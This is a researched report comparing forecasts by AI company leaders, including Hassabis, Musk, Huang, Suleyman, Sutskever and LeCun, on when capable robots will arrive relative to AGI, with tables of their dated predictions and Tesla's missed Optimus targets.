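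The split may not last. Brockman told Kantrowitz that he wanted to unify OpenAI's work as far as possible, and that image generation had already moved onto the GPT architecture. Robot control might follow, which has become more plausible since Brockman spoke because Playground found that general language models now lead its robot benchmarks. Robots would then benefit from OpenAI's spending on GPT, but GPT's delays would also hold them back. Altman said in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash* that the company had slowed parts of its frontier research and postponed a major reinforcement-learning run for safety reasons.

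### What OpenAI's program says about the dates

OpenAI is now collecting the data it lacked in 2020. Mossalgue describes a job posting, visible on September 6, 2026, for someone to manage robot data collection, including the facilities, the operators and their equipment. The manager would track the amount and quality of the data and how often the equipment is out of use. The posting covers several forms of robot. It doesn't include the program's size, but a company still hiring people to run its data collection is probably some way from a finished product.

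According to גינזבורג (2026), in *ChatGPT מקבל גוף*, OpenAI plans to put robots in factories and data centers first and perhaps in homes later. Ubergizmo also mentions construction and says home use is years away. Data centers are a convenient place to start because OpenAI needs many of them and could arrange the work to suit the robots. Because the work could be arranged this way, success there would be weak evidence that a robot could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

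The 2027 demonstration is more a plan than a forecast, and OpenAI could meet that date even if general-purpose robots were still a decade away. Dactyl solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, and OpenAI closed its robotics team a year later. A new demonstration would be more informative if OpenAI let outsiders choose the tasks and disclosed how often the robot failed and whether a person was controlling it. For robots at work, Mossalgue suggests asking which jobs they complete, how often people have to step in, and how much useful work they do between interruptions.

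## Does Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expect robots before or after AGI?

Hassabis expects a breakthrough in robotics before AGI, most likely in 2027. A breakthrough could still fall short of robots that match people at physical work, and whether those could arrive after AGI depends on which of his definitions of AGI one uses. At Davos in January 2026 he counted working robots as part of AGI, so they couldn't arrive after it. At other times he has defined AGI by cognitive abilities alone, so robots could take years longer.

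### Are robots part of AGI?

The definition that includes robots comes from a panel with Amodei at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked whether AI would come to improve itself without human help. Hassabis could see this working in coding and mathematics, but thought other fields were messier. According to the Forum's machine-generated transcript, he mentioned in passing that he also includes "physical AI, robotics working, all of these kind of things" in AGI.

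Earlier on the same panel he had accepted a narrower definition. Beddoes reminded him that he had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities arriving by the end of the decade, and he replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". The wording of the definition was hers, but he seems to have used much the same one in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang that week. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the interview, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he gave even odds of AGI by 2030 and defined it as a system with all human cognitive capabilities.

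| Occasion | What AGI includes | When he expects it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, DeepMind's London office | "All the complicated capabilities that humans can" exhibit | Five to ten years |
| September 2025, All-In Summit | PhD-level performance across the board, creativity, an understanding of the physical world | Five to ten years |
| January 2026, Bloomberg interview | All human cognitive capabilities | Even odds by 2030 |
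| January 2026, Davos panel | Working robots as well | Even odds by the end of the decade; also "five to 10 years" |
| May 2026, Axios interview and Stanford talk | No list of abilities | Around 2030, possibly 2029 |

Hassabis's March 2025 wording on AGI, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*, may or may not include physical skill. In his September remarks, transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), he says AGI must understand the physical world, which is a weaker requirement than being able to act in it.

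The definitions would agree if Hassabis counts controlling a body as a cognitive ability. Robots could then trail AGI only because their hardware was poor or too few had been built, which is also true if Amodei's definition of powerful AI is read literally. This is a guess at what Hassabis meant, and "robotics working" may require much less than matching people.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has taken a clearer position. In *Levels of AGI* (November 2023), Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues proposed judging AGI by cognitive tasks. They wrote that physical abilities make a system more general but aren't a prerequisite for AGI, and that these abilities already seemed to lag behind non-physical ones. By that definition, DeepMind could reach AGI while its robots were still clumsy. They acknowledged, however, that an AI might need a body to learn some of what it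 has to know.

Hassabis, too, seems to have expected AI to learn by acting in the world. In a conversation at Stanford in May 2026, transcribed by McDowell (2026), he said that probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers, the networks behind today's language models, had worked for language. An AI could learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world through robots or simulations. He suspects that some knowledge of the world reaches the models indirectly, through the people who rate their answers. If AI had needed to act in the world to learn language, there might be no robotics lag to forecast, because it would have had to pick up some physical skill in the process.

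### How his date for AGI has moved

The two dates Hassabis gave at Davos don't fit together well. Five to ten years from January 2026 is early 2031 to early 2036, but he also gave even odds of AGI by the end of the decade, before that range begins. He had been saying "five to ten years" since at least March 2025, so he was probably repeating a round figure. He was still more cautious than Amodei, who expected AI to beat humans at everything in perhaps one or two years.

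By late May, Hassabis had dropped the longer range. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he said that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. He still expected it around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible, and he was more confident that the industry was on the right technical path. At Stanford he said 2030, plus or minus a year. He also told Axios that some of his language that month was deliberately provocative because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He had said, for instance, that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity".

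If AGI includes robots, Hassabis's May forecast puts working robots between 2029 and 2031. Amodei's remark to Patel implied capable robots between early 2028 and early 2031. So the two men could disagree by about two years on cognitive AI and still expect robots at nearly the same time.

### Forecasts of a breakthrough

Hassabis has been more consistent about the next big step in robotics, which he has predicted repeatedly and in similar words.

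| Occasion | What he expected | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, All-In Summit | A "real wow moment" in the next couple of years | By about September 2027 |
| November 2025, WIRED | A "breakthrough moment in the next couple of years" | By about November 2027 |
| January 2026, Bloomberg | A "breakthrough moment in physical intelligence" in 18 months to two years | Mid-2027 to January 2028 |
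| January 2026, Fortune | "Breakthrough moments" over the next 18 months or so | By about mid-2027 |
| January 2026, Davos panel | Robotics "may have its sort of breakout moment" | Perhaps by January 2027 |

The WIRED quotation appears in Semafor's *DeepMind deepens push into robotics* (2025). The Fortune interview, also recorded at Davos, was published on February 11 as *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026). Before giving his forecast in that interview, Hassabis said that robotics still needed more research.

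The panel remark is the weakest evidence of the five. Beddoes had asked what would change before the three of them met again, which she hoped would be in a year. Hassabis first described what AI would need if self-improvement didn't "deliver the goods on its own", then said that robotics "may" break out. He may have meant only that robotics would break out eventually.

If AGI arrives between 2029 and 2031, a breakthrough between mid-2027 and January 2028 would come one to four and a half years before it. This doesn't mean that Hassabis expects robots to match people before AGI, because a "wow moment" needs only a striking demonstration. ChatGPT was that moment for language models, years before they could do a day's work unaided. When the investor David Friedberg asked Hassabis at the All-In Summit how many robots there would be in five or seven years, he said there would "eventually" be millions,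 and gave no date.

### Software now, hardware later

At the All-In Summit, Hassabis mainly blamed software for the slow progress of robots. He said the algorithms needed more development, and the general-purpose models underneath them had to become more reliable and understand their surroundings better. He expected this within a couple of years. He said an understanding of the physical world was "probably what's missing" from robotics.

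His worry about hardware was largely about timing. Once a company builds a factory to make tens or hundreds of thousands of one robot, it can't easily change the design, and a more dexterous robot might appear six months later. It therefore makes sense to wait until the hardware is good enough, and the faster designs improve, the stronger the reason to wait. If other robot makers reason the same way, robots could remain scarce for some time after the software works.

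By January, Hassabis was putting more emphasis on robot hardware. Stellar Moments lists three obstacles from the Bloomberg interview: algorithms that need to be more robust and learn from less data, the difficulty of making synthetic data for physical tasks, and hardware, especially hands. Hassabis had spent much of 2025 studying robotics, and said it had given him "a newfound appreciation for the human hand".

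Hardware could also slow AI's ability to improve itself, which many lab leaders expect to bring AGI quickly. AI already helps to write the code for the next generation of AI, and if it took over the research as well, each generation could build a better one with little human help. Hassabis pointed out on the Davos panel that this works best where an AI can check its own answers quickly. An AI can often test a program within seconds, but a chemist may have to make a compound to check a prediction. With robots, he said, "you've got hardware in the loop", and that may limit how fast AI can improve itself. Even if an AI can design a better robot hand quickly, the hand still has to be built and tested.

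This makes the choice of definition matter even more. If AGI is purely cognitive, self-improvement could bring it sooner and lengthen the wait for robots afterward. If AGI includes robots, slow hardware would delay AGI itself. Hassabis also suggested that in some fields AI may need to reach AGI before it can improve itself without people. If robotics is one of those fields and AGI includes robots, people will have to help robots reach the required standard, because AI won't be able to improve itself without people in robotics until AGI has arrived.

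Amodei's forecast of a short lag depends on powerful AI transforming robotics after it arrives. Hassabis expects a breakthrough in robotics without that help, while AGI is still years away. His forecast therefore depends less on when AGI arrives and is easier to check against what DeepMind builds in the meantime.

### What DeepMind has built

Semafor reported that in 2021 DeepMind's robotics chief put robotics ten years behind the rest of AI, partly because data was so hard to gather. DeepMind has since narrowed that gap. The ten-year figure describes how far behind robotics was at the time, not how long robots will take to match people after AI does.

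The company's main approach is to adapt Gemini, its general-purpose model, to robots. At the All-In Summit, Hassabis described the Gemini Robotics models as Gemini with extra training on robot data. In 2025 the models controlled pairs of robot arms at a table, and a person could tell them to put a yellow object into a red bucket. Hassabis wants to supply such models to many robot makers, much as Google supplies Android to phone makers, while also designing some models and robots together.

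DeepMind is also working on world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change. One of these models, Genie 3, turns a written description into a world that users can move around in, and keeps it consistent for a minute or two. DeepMind trained it on video and some material from game engines, without programming in any laws of physics. Hassabis argues that a model that can generate realistic water and moving objects must have learned something about how they behave. He thinks robots lack this understanding.

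DeepMind depends on partners for robot bodies. It is working with Boston Dynamics, which makes some of the most advanced legged robots, and it hired that company's former chief technology officer in November 2025. The partnership is starting with car manufacturing, and in January 2026 Hassabis expected prototypes to be at work within about a year.

On July 30, 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2, its first model to control a humanoid's whole body. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a robot following a single instruction to fetch a watering can from a table and put it in a bin on a low shelf. A smaller version of the model can adapt to a new robot body with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training, which matters because robot training data is scarce. On finer work, the system unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time,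 but it tied a trash bag only 44% of the time and sealed a ziplock bag only 40% of the time. The robots were also slow, and Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal.

Hassabis has set a higher standard for AI on computers. He told Bloomberg that an agent that is good at 95% of a task is no use to someone who wants to hand over the whole job. His figure is the share of a task an agent can do, while the robot figures are shares of successful attempts. Still, a household robot that fails more than half the time when tying the trash bag needs someone standing by.

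DeepMind released another version on November 10. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. Two major releases in under four months are consistent with a breakthrough in 2027. But Hassabis never specified what a robot would have to do, so almost any impressive demonstration could count as a breakthrough.

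Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's CEO on August 5 in a restructuring that followed model delays and several high-profile departures, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind. *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying at the time that AGI was "close at hand". DeepMind said much the same in September when it launched an institute to study what comes after AGI, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

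In August, Hassabis was probably thinking of cognitive AI, in which case robots could arrive after AGI. If he had still counted robots as part of AGI, he would also have been saying that working robots were close, less than a week after DeepMind released the model that struggled with trash bags.

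## What does Elon Musk claim as head of both an AI lab and a robot maker?

Musk expects AI to be able to do anything a person can do at a computer by the end of 2026. He expects Tesla to start delivering its humanoid robot, Optimus, to other companies around the end of 2027. These dates suggest a lag of about a year, but Tesla has missed most of Musk's earlier targets for Optimus, and a robot ready for its first customers could still be far from matching people at physical work.

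### The two companies

Musk's AI lab, xAI, makes the Grok models and is part of his rocket company, SpaceX. The Optimus robot belongs to his carmaker, Tesla. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’* that SpaceX's share listing in June 2026 made Musk the world's first trillionaire. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*, Musk holds 84% of the votes in SpaceX and 20% in Tesla.

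Tesla and SpaceX negotiated over a merger in the fall, but announced on December 7 that they had failed to agree on a price and other terms. Berkowitz (2026), in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*, points out that Musk controls both companies and that the announcement could be part of the negotiation.

### Computer work before physical work

Musk separated digital from physical work most clearly in an interview on the Moonshots podcast, which Singju Post (2026) dates to January 6, 2026. Fortune quotes him as saying that for "anything short of shaping atoms", AI could already do "probably half or more of those jobs". He expected office jobs to disappear first because of competition. In Stellar Moments' summary, companies run entirely by AI would "demolish" those that still used people for some of the work, much as spreadsheets replaced whole floors of human calculators.

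The dates he gave in that interview imply a lag of one to two years. He expected AGI in 2026, according to *Elon Musk (Moonshots)*, a blog summary by kellychang2713 (2026), and Stellar Moments reports that he expected large numbers of robots in two years, around the start of 2028. However, those robots need not be very skilled. Musk also made bolder claims about skill. In October 2025 he had told investors that Optimus would work as the world's most advanced surgeon, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*. On Moonshots he said it would surpass the best human surgeons in about three years, which would be two to three years after AGI. But surgeons work in a carefully prepared room, so even a robot that excelled at surgery might struggle in an ordinary kitchen.

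Musk's next long interview was with Patel and John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on February 5 (Fortune, 2026). He told Patel that he would be surprised if "digital human emulation" had not been solved by the end of the year. He meant AI that can do anything a person with a computer can do, which he called the most AI could achieve "before you have a physical Optimus". This is a clearer starting point for measuring the lag than most definitions of AGI.

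Musk gave no date for robots to reach the same standard. When Patel asked what share of the human work in a Tesla factory the third version of Optimus could do, Musk guessed 10% to 20%, "maybe more, I don't know". So by his estimates, when AI could do everything people do at a computer, Optimus would be able to do only a small part of the work in Tesla's factories.

The lag between digital AI and robots implied by Musk's forecasts has grown since 2024. In April of that year he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest person would probably arrive in 2025, or within two years. Later that month he told investors that Tesla might sell Optimus robots to outside customers by the end of 2025, which left almost no gap between the two forecasts. By late 2026 he had pushed back his forecast for AGI by about a year at most and his forecast for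 deliveries to outside customers by two years.

Full automation would take far longer. Musk has said that AI and robotics will make work optional in 10 to 20 years (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*). If AGI arrived in 2026, machines would need one or two more decades to take over the rest of the economy's work. This forecast includes the time robots need to spread, so it doesn't conflict with the shorter ones.

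Musk's companies don't appear to have built the complete digital worker yet. On October 13 he said Tesla's Digital Optimus software could get about halfway through the video game Diablo by watching the screen, according to BriefTea's *Tesla's Optimus AI plays Counter-Strike and Diablo by watching, says Musk*. He gave no video or scores. In early December he presented Groktimus, which combines Tesla's vision technology with Grok to operate a computer in real time. It also played games. The February forecast covered every company's AI, though, so another company could still fulfill it.

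함 (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*, describes the game-playing Groktimus demonstration as a way to show off general control technology for the Optimus robot. Musk is making much the same bet as Amodei, who thinks skill at playing video games and using computer screens could carry over to real machines.

### What Tesla promised and what happened

Musk announced Optimus in August 2021 and later began setting production targets, some of which are hard to date. Finxter's *10,000 Humanoid Surgeons?!* quotes him as planning "roughly 10,000" robots for 2025 and attributes the remark to the October 2025 earnings call, but he made it in January. The trading platform Longport reports a lower target of 5,000 for 2025 and 50,000 for 2026. Hawkins, in *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, covers the plans Tesla published in January 2026. The high-volume target comes from a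 summary of a March interview, Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026). The summary also contains an AI forecast for "2024", which must be an error, so it can't be used to work out the lag between AI and robots. The latest targets come from the October 21, 2026 earnings call, which Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

| Announced | Target | Outcome |
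|---|---|---|
| August 2021, Tesla AI Day | A prototype, probably in 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 |
| September 2022, Tesla AI Day | Orders within three to five years, at a price probably below $20,000 | Tesla now plans its first outside deliveries for about the end of 2027 |
| April 2024, earnings call | Useful work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | In January 2026 Musk said Tesla was not yet using Optimus in its factories in a material way |
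| April 2024, earnings call | Outside sales, possibly by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025, earnings call | About 10,000 robots planned for 2025, with several thousand likely | Missed |
| 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 | Musk reportedly dropped the target, mainly because of the hand |
| 2025 | 50,000 robots in 2026 | Tesla was only starting production in October and gave no output figure |
| October 2025, earnings call | Third version possibly ready to show by the first quarter of 2026 | On March 17 a podcast with Musk still had the title "Optimus 3 Is Coming" |
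| January 2026, earnings report | First production line starts before the end of 2026 | Met |
| January 2026, Moonshots | Better than the best surgeons in about three years | Not yet due |
| March 2026, Moonshots | High-volume production by summer 2027 | In October Musk said full production was at least a year away |
| October 2026, earnings call | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

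Tesla has met some of its targets for showing or starting something, such as the first prototype and the first production line, but has missed its targets for outside sales, robot numbers and how much work the robots would do. Even the start of production is a little unclear. Tesla said in July that Optimus was in production at its factory in Fremont, California, according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026), but in October it described the robots coming off the Fremont line as the first of production quality. It still published no figures for output, orders or revenue, as 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, and Musk warned investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

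The price of Optimus is also unsettled. In February, Patel mentioned Chinese humanoids that sell for $6,000 or $13,000. Musk replied that Optimus would cost more because it is bigger, stronger and more intelligent, "but not a lot more".

The date for a much smaller promise may be slipping too. On the October call, Musk promised a video within a month or two of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance. By November 19 he was promising it within the next two months, according to 科创板日报's *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展！马斯克：两个月内放出交互视频* (2026). That moves the latest date from about December 21 to the middle of January.

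### Is the problem intelligence, hands or manufacture?

Musk told Patel in February that only three things about humanoid robots are hard: real-world intelligence, the hand and manufacturing at scale. Tesla has had trouble with all three, but the hand best explains the targets the company has missed so far.

Longport reports that the hand was the main reason Musk dropped the 2025 target. In February he called it harder than all the other mechanical and electrical parts combined, yet claimed that Optimus already had a hand with the full range of movement of a human one. Eight months later, when an analyst asked which parts of the design were still changing, a Tesla engineer named the hand as one of the hardest, and Musk agreed it was the main issue. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough for constant use, and unlike human skin they can't heal. Tesla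 also doubts the reliability of the custom gears, and Musk wants to be sure the whole robot doesn't wear out after a month.

Musk said in February that Tesla had the hand and in October that it didn't. Durability could explain the difference, because a prototype hand may make all the right movements and still break too soon to be worth selling.

Manufacturing is difficult mainly because Tesla can't buy the parts. Optimus has about 10,000 of them, according to Musk, and Tesla had to design its own motors, gears and electronics. The part in shortest supply will limit how many robots it can build. Tesla has already installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year, about 20,000 a week, but Musk said it would take at least another year to reach that rate, partly because some of the design was still changing.

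Musk has been slower to acknowledge that intelligence is a problem for robots. In February he said that Optimus would use "very much the same AI" as Tesla's cars. A car turns 1.5 gigabytes of video a second into 2 kilobytes of commands, and he argued that a robot does essentially the same thing. Patel objected that a car mostly has to steer and change speed, while a robot has dozens of joints to control. He added that Tesla had learned from millions of hours of human driving, but it can't collect the same kind of data by selling robots that don't work. Musk accepted that this was an important limitation.

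His solution is an "Optimus Academy", where thousands of robots will practice a wide range of tasks while millions of simulated ones practice in software. Tesla will use the real robots' results to correct errors in the simulation. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that the robots will start with training on human data and then improve through trial and error. In October, Musk compared the process to raising a toddler and said it would take 10,000 to 20,000 robots (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). He also said that Tesla was still working through problems with the AI's design.

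Tesla therefore has to solve the three problems partly in sequence. It needs durable hands before it can build thousands of good robots, and it needs thousands of robots to train the AI. The Fremont line could make enough robots for the academy in a week at full speed, but Musk doesn't expect it to reach full speed until late 2027 at the earliest. He expects to have solved the AI problems at about the same time, so the robots would have little time to practice unless Tesla builds many of them well before then.

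Altman said in October that a robot's brain is harder to create than its body. Tesla's experience is consistent with this, since its AI is unfinished too, but it also shows that problems with the body can delay work on the brain. Tesla would probably have missed its 2025 targets even with better AI.

### Tesla's advantages

Few companies can match Tesla's experience of making complicated machines in large numbers. It delivered 486,532 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026 and has now delivered more than 10 million in all, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. A million robots a year would be about half the number of cars it delivers annually at that rate. Tesla is also preparing a line in Texas that could eventually make 10 million robots a year. It stopped making the Model S and Model X to make room for Optimus in Fremont, which suggests that the robot is more than a publicity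 project.

Musk promised self-driving for years before Tesla could deliver it, but by the end of September 2026 Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometers without a driver. This precedent is better evidence that robots will arrive eventually than that they will arrive soon. Collison pointed out in February that impressive self-driving demonstrations had appeared ten years earlier, while robotaxi services were only then expanding. If Optimus took a similar time after its first convincing demonstrations, it would come into widespread use in the second half of the 2030s.

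The driving data is less of an advantage. It can help a robot recognize objects and move around them, but it contains nothing about how to hold a glass, so Musk still needs the academy.

Tesla is also spending heavily. In the third quarter its research and development costs rose 69% from a year earlier to $2.76 billion, and its capital spending more than doubled to $4.73 billion. These figures cover cars, chips and data centers as well as robots, so Tesla's spending on Optimus alone is unknown. Capital spending was well below the roughly $7.5 billion analysts had expected, and Tesla lowered its full-year forecast to about $20 billion.

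### Demonstrations and incentives

Tesla has made Optimus look more capable than it was. At an event on October 10, 2024, the robots danced, served guests and chatted with them. News organizations then found that people had controlled many of these actions remotely, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *テスラが人型ロボットOptimusの遠隔操作によるデモを自律動作であるかのように披露した*. Investors and analysts called the presentation misleading, but an Nvidia executive argued that teleoperation was itself an achievement. The event suggests that the robot's body, if not its AI, was good enough to serve guests. On the earnings call two weeks later, Tesla took questions from only two analysts. According to The Information, another analyst, William Stein of Truist Securities, complained afterwards that Musk had offered no more detail on Optimus.

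Musk also stands to gain a great deal if investors believe in the robot. In 2025 Tesla proposed giving him shares worth up to about $1 trillion, a plan mentioned in *Elon Musk Worries About Controlling Tesla's ‘Robotic Military’*, and shareholders approved it that November. He receives the shares in stages as Tesla's market value rises and it meets operating goals, including delivering a million robots.

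Musk can raise Tesla's market value with promises, but he can't meet the robot goal that way. Tesla was worth nearly $1.62 trillion in early December 2026, about 500 times what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Cars can't justify that price, so investors must be paying largely for products Tesla has barely begun to sell, including robotaxis and Optimus.

Most AI lab leaders have a stronger financial interest in predicting early dates for cognitive AI than for robots. Musk has an interest in both, because optimism about Grok helps SpaceX and optimism about Optimus helps Tesla. His robot dates have slipped further than his AI dates since 2024, so the two biases don't seem to cancel out, and the lag he implies is probably too short.

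Musk's admissions deserve more weight than his targets. On the October call, he told investors not to expect large sales in 2027, even though the recent 43% fall in Tesla's quarterly profit gave him good reason to promise them.

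## What do the heads of other AI companies say?

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in January 2026 that humanoid robots would match people that year, but by March he was talking about three to five years. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI has given a date for automating office work, but it doesn't cover physical work. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence thinks AI can't yet learn as people do, which holds back both computer work and robots. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, rejects the idea that language models will master cognitive work first and capable robots will follow.

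### Has robotics had its "ChatGPT moment"?

Nvidia sells robot makers chips, simulators and AI models but doesn't build robots itself. In January 2025, at the CES electronics show, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, introduced Cosmos, a platform that generates realistic training scenes for robots and cars. He said the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was "around the corner". Fortune (2025) described Cosmos as part of Nvidia's effort to create the next wave of AI rather than just benefit from the current one.

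Huang used the phrase again at the next CES, on January 5, 2026. A press release from NVIDIA (2026) quotes him: "The ChatGPT moment for robotics is here." But in his keynote he said it was "nearly here", a difference that Fortune (2026) pointed out. In another statement, quoted in Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), he spoke about physical AI in general and named robotaxis among the first to benefit.

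The moment he predicted has arguably come if driverless cars count, since Tesla's robotaxis alone had driven millions of kilometers by the fall. It hasn't come by Altman's standard, which is that ordinary people can try a capable robot for themselves.

Huang made a much bolder forecast the day after the keynote. Asked how long humanoid robots would take to reach human-level ability, he replied, "This year," according to TechSpot (2026). But he also said fine motor skills were extremely hard, because hands and motors are difficult to build and robots need a sense of touch. He expected walking to improve first, then large movements and grasping, and fine dexterity last, which seems hard to fit into one year.

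By March 19 his estimate was longer. In an interview with the All-In podcast, he predicted that robots would be everywhere in three to five years, according to Longport. In other accounts of the interview, he predicted only that capable humanoids would have become reasonable products by then.

| When Huang said it | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | ChatGPT moment for robotics | "Around the corner" |
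| January 5, 2026 | ChatGPT moment for robotics or physical AI | "Here" or "nearly here" |
| January 6, 2026 | Humanoids match human ability | 2026 |
| March 19, 2026 | Robots are everywhere, or humanoids are reasonable products | Early 2029 to early 2031 |

That same week, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman released on March 22, Huang said, "I think we've achieved AGI." Together, the two interviews imply that robots will trail digital AI by three to five years. But TechSpot reports that he then conceded that today's systems may not match human capability, and Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, notes that recent research papers contradict his claim. Huang also told All-In that every engineer would have 100 AI agents, according to ChainCatcher's transcript, so the AGI he has in mind still leaves engineers with work to do. If AI that fully matches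 people at cognitive work comes later, his robot dates imply a shorter lag.

His account of how language models developed provides a rough check on those dates. In a May conversation transcribed in Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026), he said AI had become useful only "in the last several months". He credited Anthropic's Claude Code, which he called the first agent that could do really productive work. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so by his account language models took about three years after that to become really useful. If robots had their ChatGPT moment in January 2026 and took just as long, they would become useful around the start of 2029. That fits his March estimate but not his January one.

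Nvidia's head of robotics, Deepu Talla, doesn't think humanoids are close to human level. On November 9, 2026, he told reporters in Seoul that self-driving cars and mobile warehouse robots had entered early commercial use, as 권 (2026) reports in *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"*. Talla said that factories and warehouses had installed about ten times as many mobile robots in the past year as in the year before. But he said very precise work with five fingers still needed considerable research because the robot's brain wasn't good enough. Huang had emphasized the hand instead. With seven weeks of the year left, Talla's assessment all but ruled out Huang's January forecast.

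Robots are still a small part of Nvidia's business. In August, Parekh, citing The Wall Street Journal, put its physical AI revenue at about $10 billion a year, roughly 3% of the total, and that $10 billion includes cars and drones. Huang gave higher figures on the BG2 podcast in October, according to Huxiu's *黄仁勋回应AI泡沫质疑* (2026). He said physical AI had brought in $5 billion two years earlier, more than $10 billion last year and $10 billion in the first half of this year, and that an expectation of $100 billion was too low. If revenue reached $20 billion this year and kept doubling, it would pass $100 billion in a little over two years.

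Such growth wouldn't show that robots were doing useful work, because developers buy chips to train and test them long before that. Nvidia gets paid even if a robot is late or never works. That gives Huang a reason to say that robots are close, and he loses less than a robot maker would if he is wrong.

### Suleyman's date for office work

Suleyman's forecast covers digital AI but not robots. In a Financial Times interview that Fortune (2026) covered on February 13, he predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he was talking about work "where you're sitting down at a computer", such as law, accounting, project management and marketing, and he expected AI to fully automate most of those tasks within 12 to 18 months.

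Suleyman's forecast is for some time between February and August 2027. It is slightly weaker than Musk's, which covers all computer work by the end of 2026. But it is bolder in one respect, because fully automating a task requires that AI can do the work and that companies adopt it. Amodei allows extra years for adoption, while Suleyman gives one date for both.

Suleyman gave no date for physical work, so his forecast doesn't show how long he expects robots to lag. Subtracting his date from someone else's forecast for robots would give a lag that neither person predicted. Microsoft sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office workers, so he has a clear commercial interest in his forecast about office work.

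### Sutskever and the missing way of learning

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist before he started Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever* (November 25, 2025), Patel asked him when an AI would be able to learn as well as a person and so surpass people. Sutskever guessed 5 to 20 years, or between late 2030 and late 2045. He didn't give a separate date for robots.

His main argument was that AI models generalize much worse than people, and he used robots as an example. A robot can become dexterous with a huge amount of practice in simulation, but training one in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person does "seems very out of reach".

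Evolution may be part of the explanation, since, as Moravec argued, it gave people a head start in seeing and moving. Sutskever says even a five-year-old can recognize cars well enough to drive, which is partly why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But evolution probably doesn't explain why people also learn mathematics and programming reliably from few examples. Sutskever concludes that people have a better general method of learning, which AI researchers still need to find.

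If he is right, the lag could be short even though both dates are far away. He describes superintelligence as a mind that can learn every job, not one that already knows them all, so it could presumably learn plumbing as well as accounting. Patel later put similar reasoning to Amodei. But the argument about evolution is also a reason to expect some lag. An AI that learned as well as a human would still lack the head start in movement that humans inherit, so it might master accounting well before plumbing.

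Sutskever and Amodei disagree about how far today's methods will go. Amodei expects that a model trained on enough different tasks will generalize to robots. Sutskever told Patel that current approaches would "go some distance and then peter out". He has a stake in this, since his company has raised $3 billion to pursue a different technical approach.

### LeCun's dissent

LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years. He thinks that developers have mistaken skill with language for intelligence, and that the same lack of understanding that limits robots also keeps AI from reaching human level.

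LeCun agrees that there is a market for language models but firmly rejects the idea that they will lead to human-level intelligence (Gamble, *AI for the Real World*). He told an audience at Brown University on April 1, 2026, that systems that can manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In January he had warned in The New York Times that the industry was heading for a dead end, according to NYU's summary (2026).

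LeCun's technical argument starts with how language models learn, which is by predicting the next token in a text. Because the list of possible tokens is fixed, a model can give each one a probability. The physical world has no such list of possible outcomes. If someone stands a pen on its tip and lets go, anyone can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction. A model that tries to predict every detail of the scene will waste computation on the direction. LeCun wants models that learn which details can be predicted and ignore the rest.

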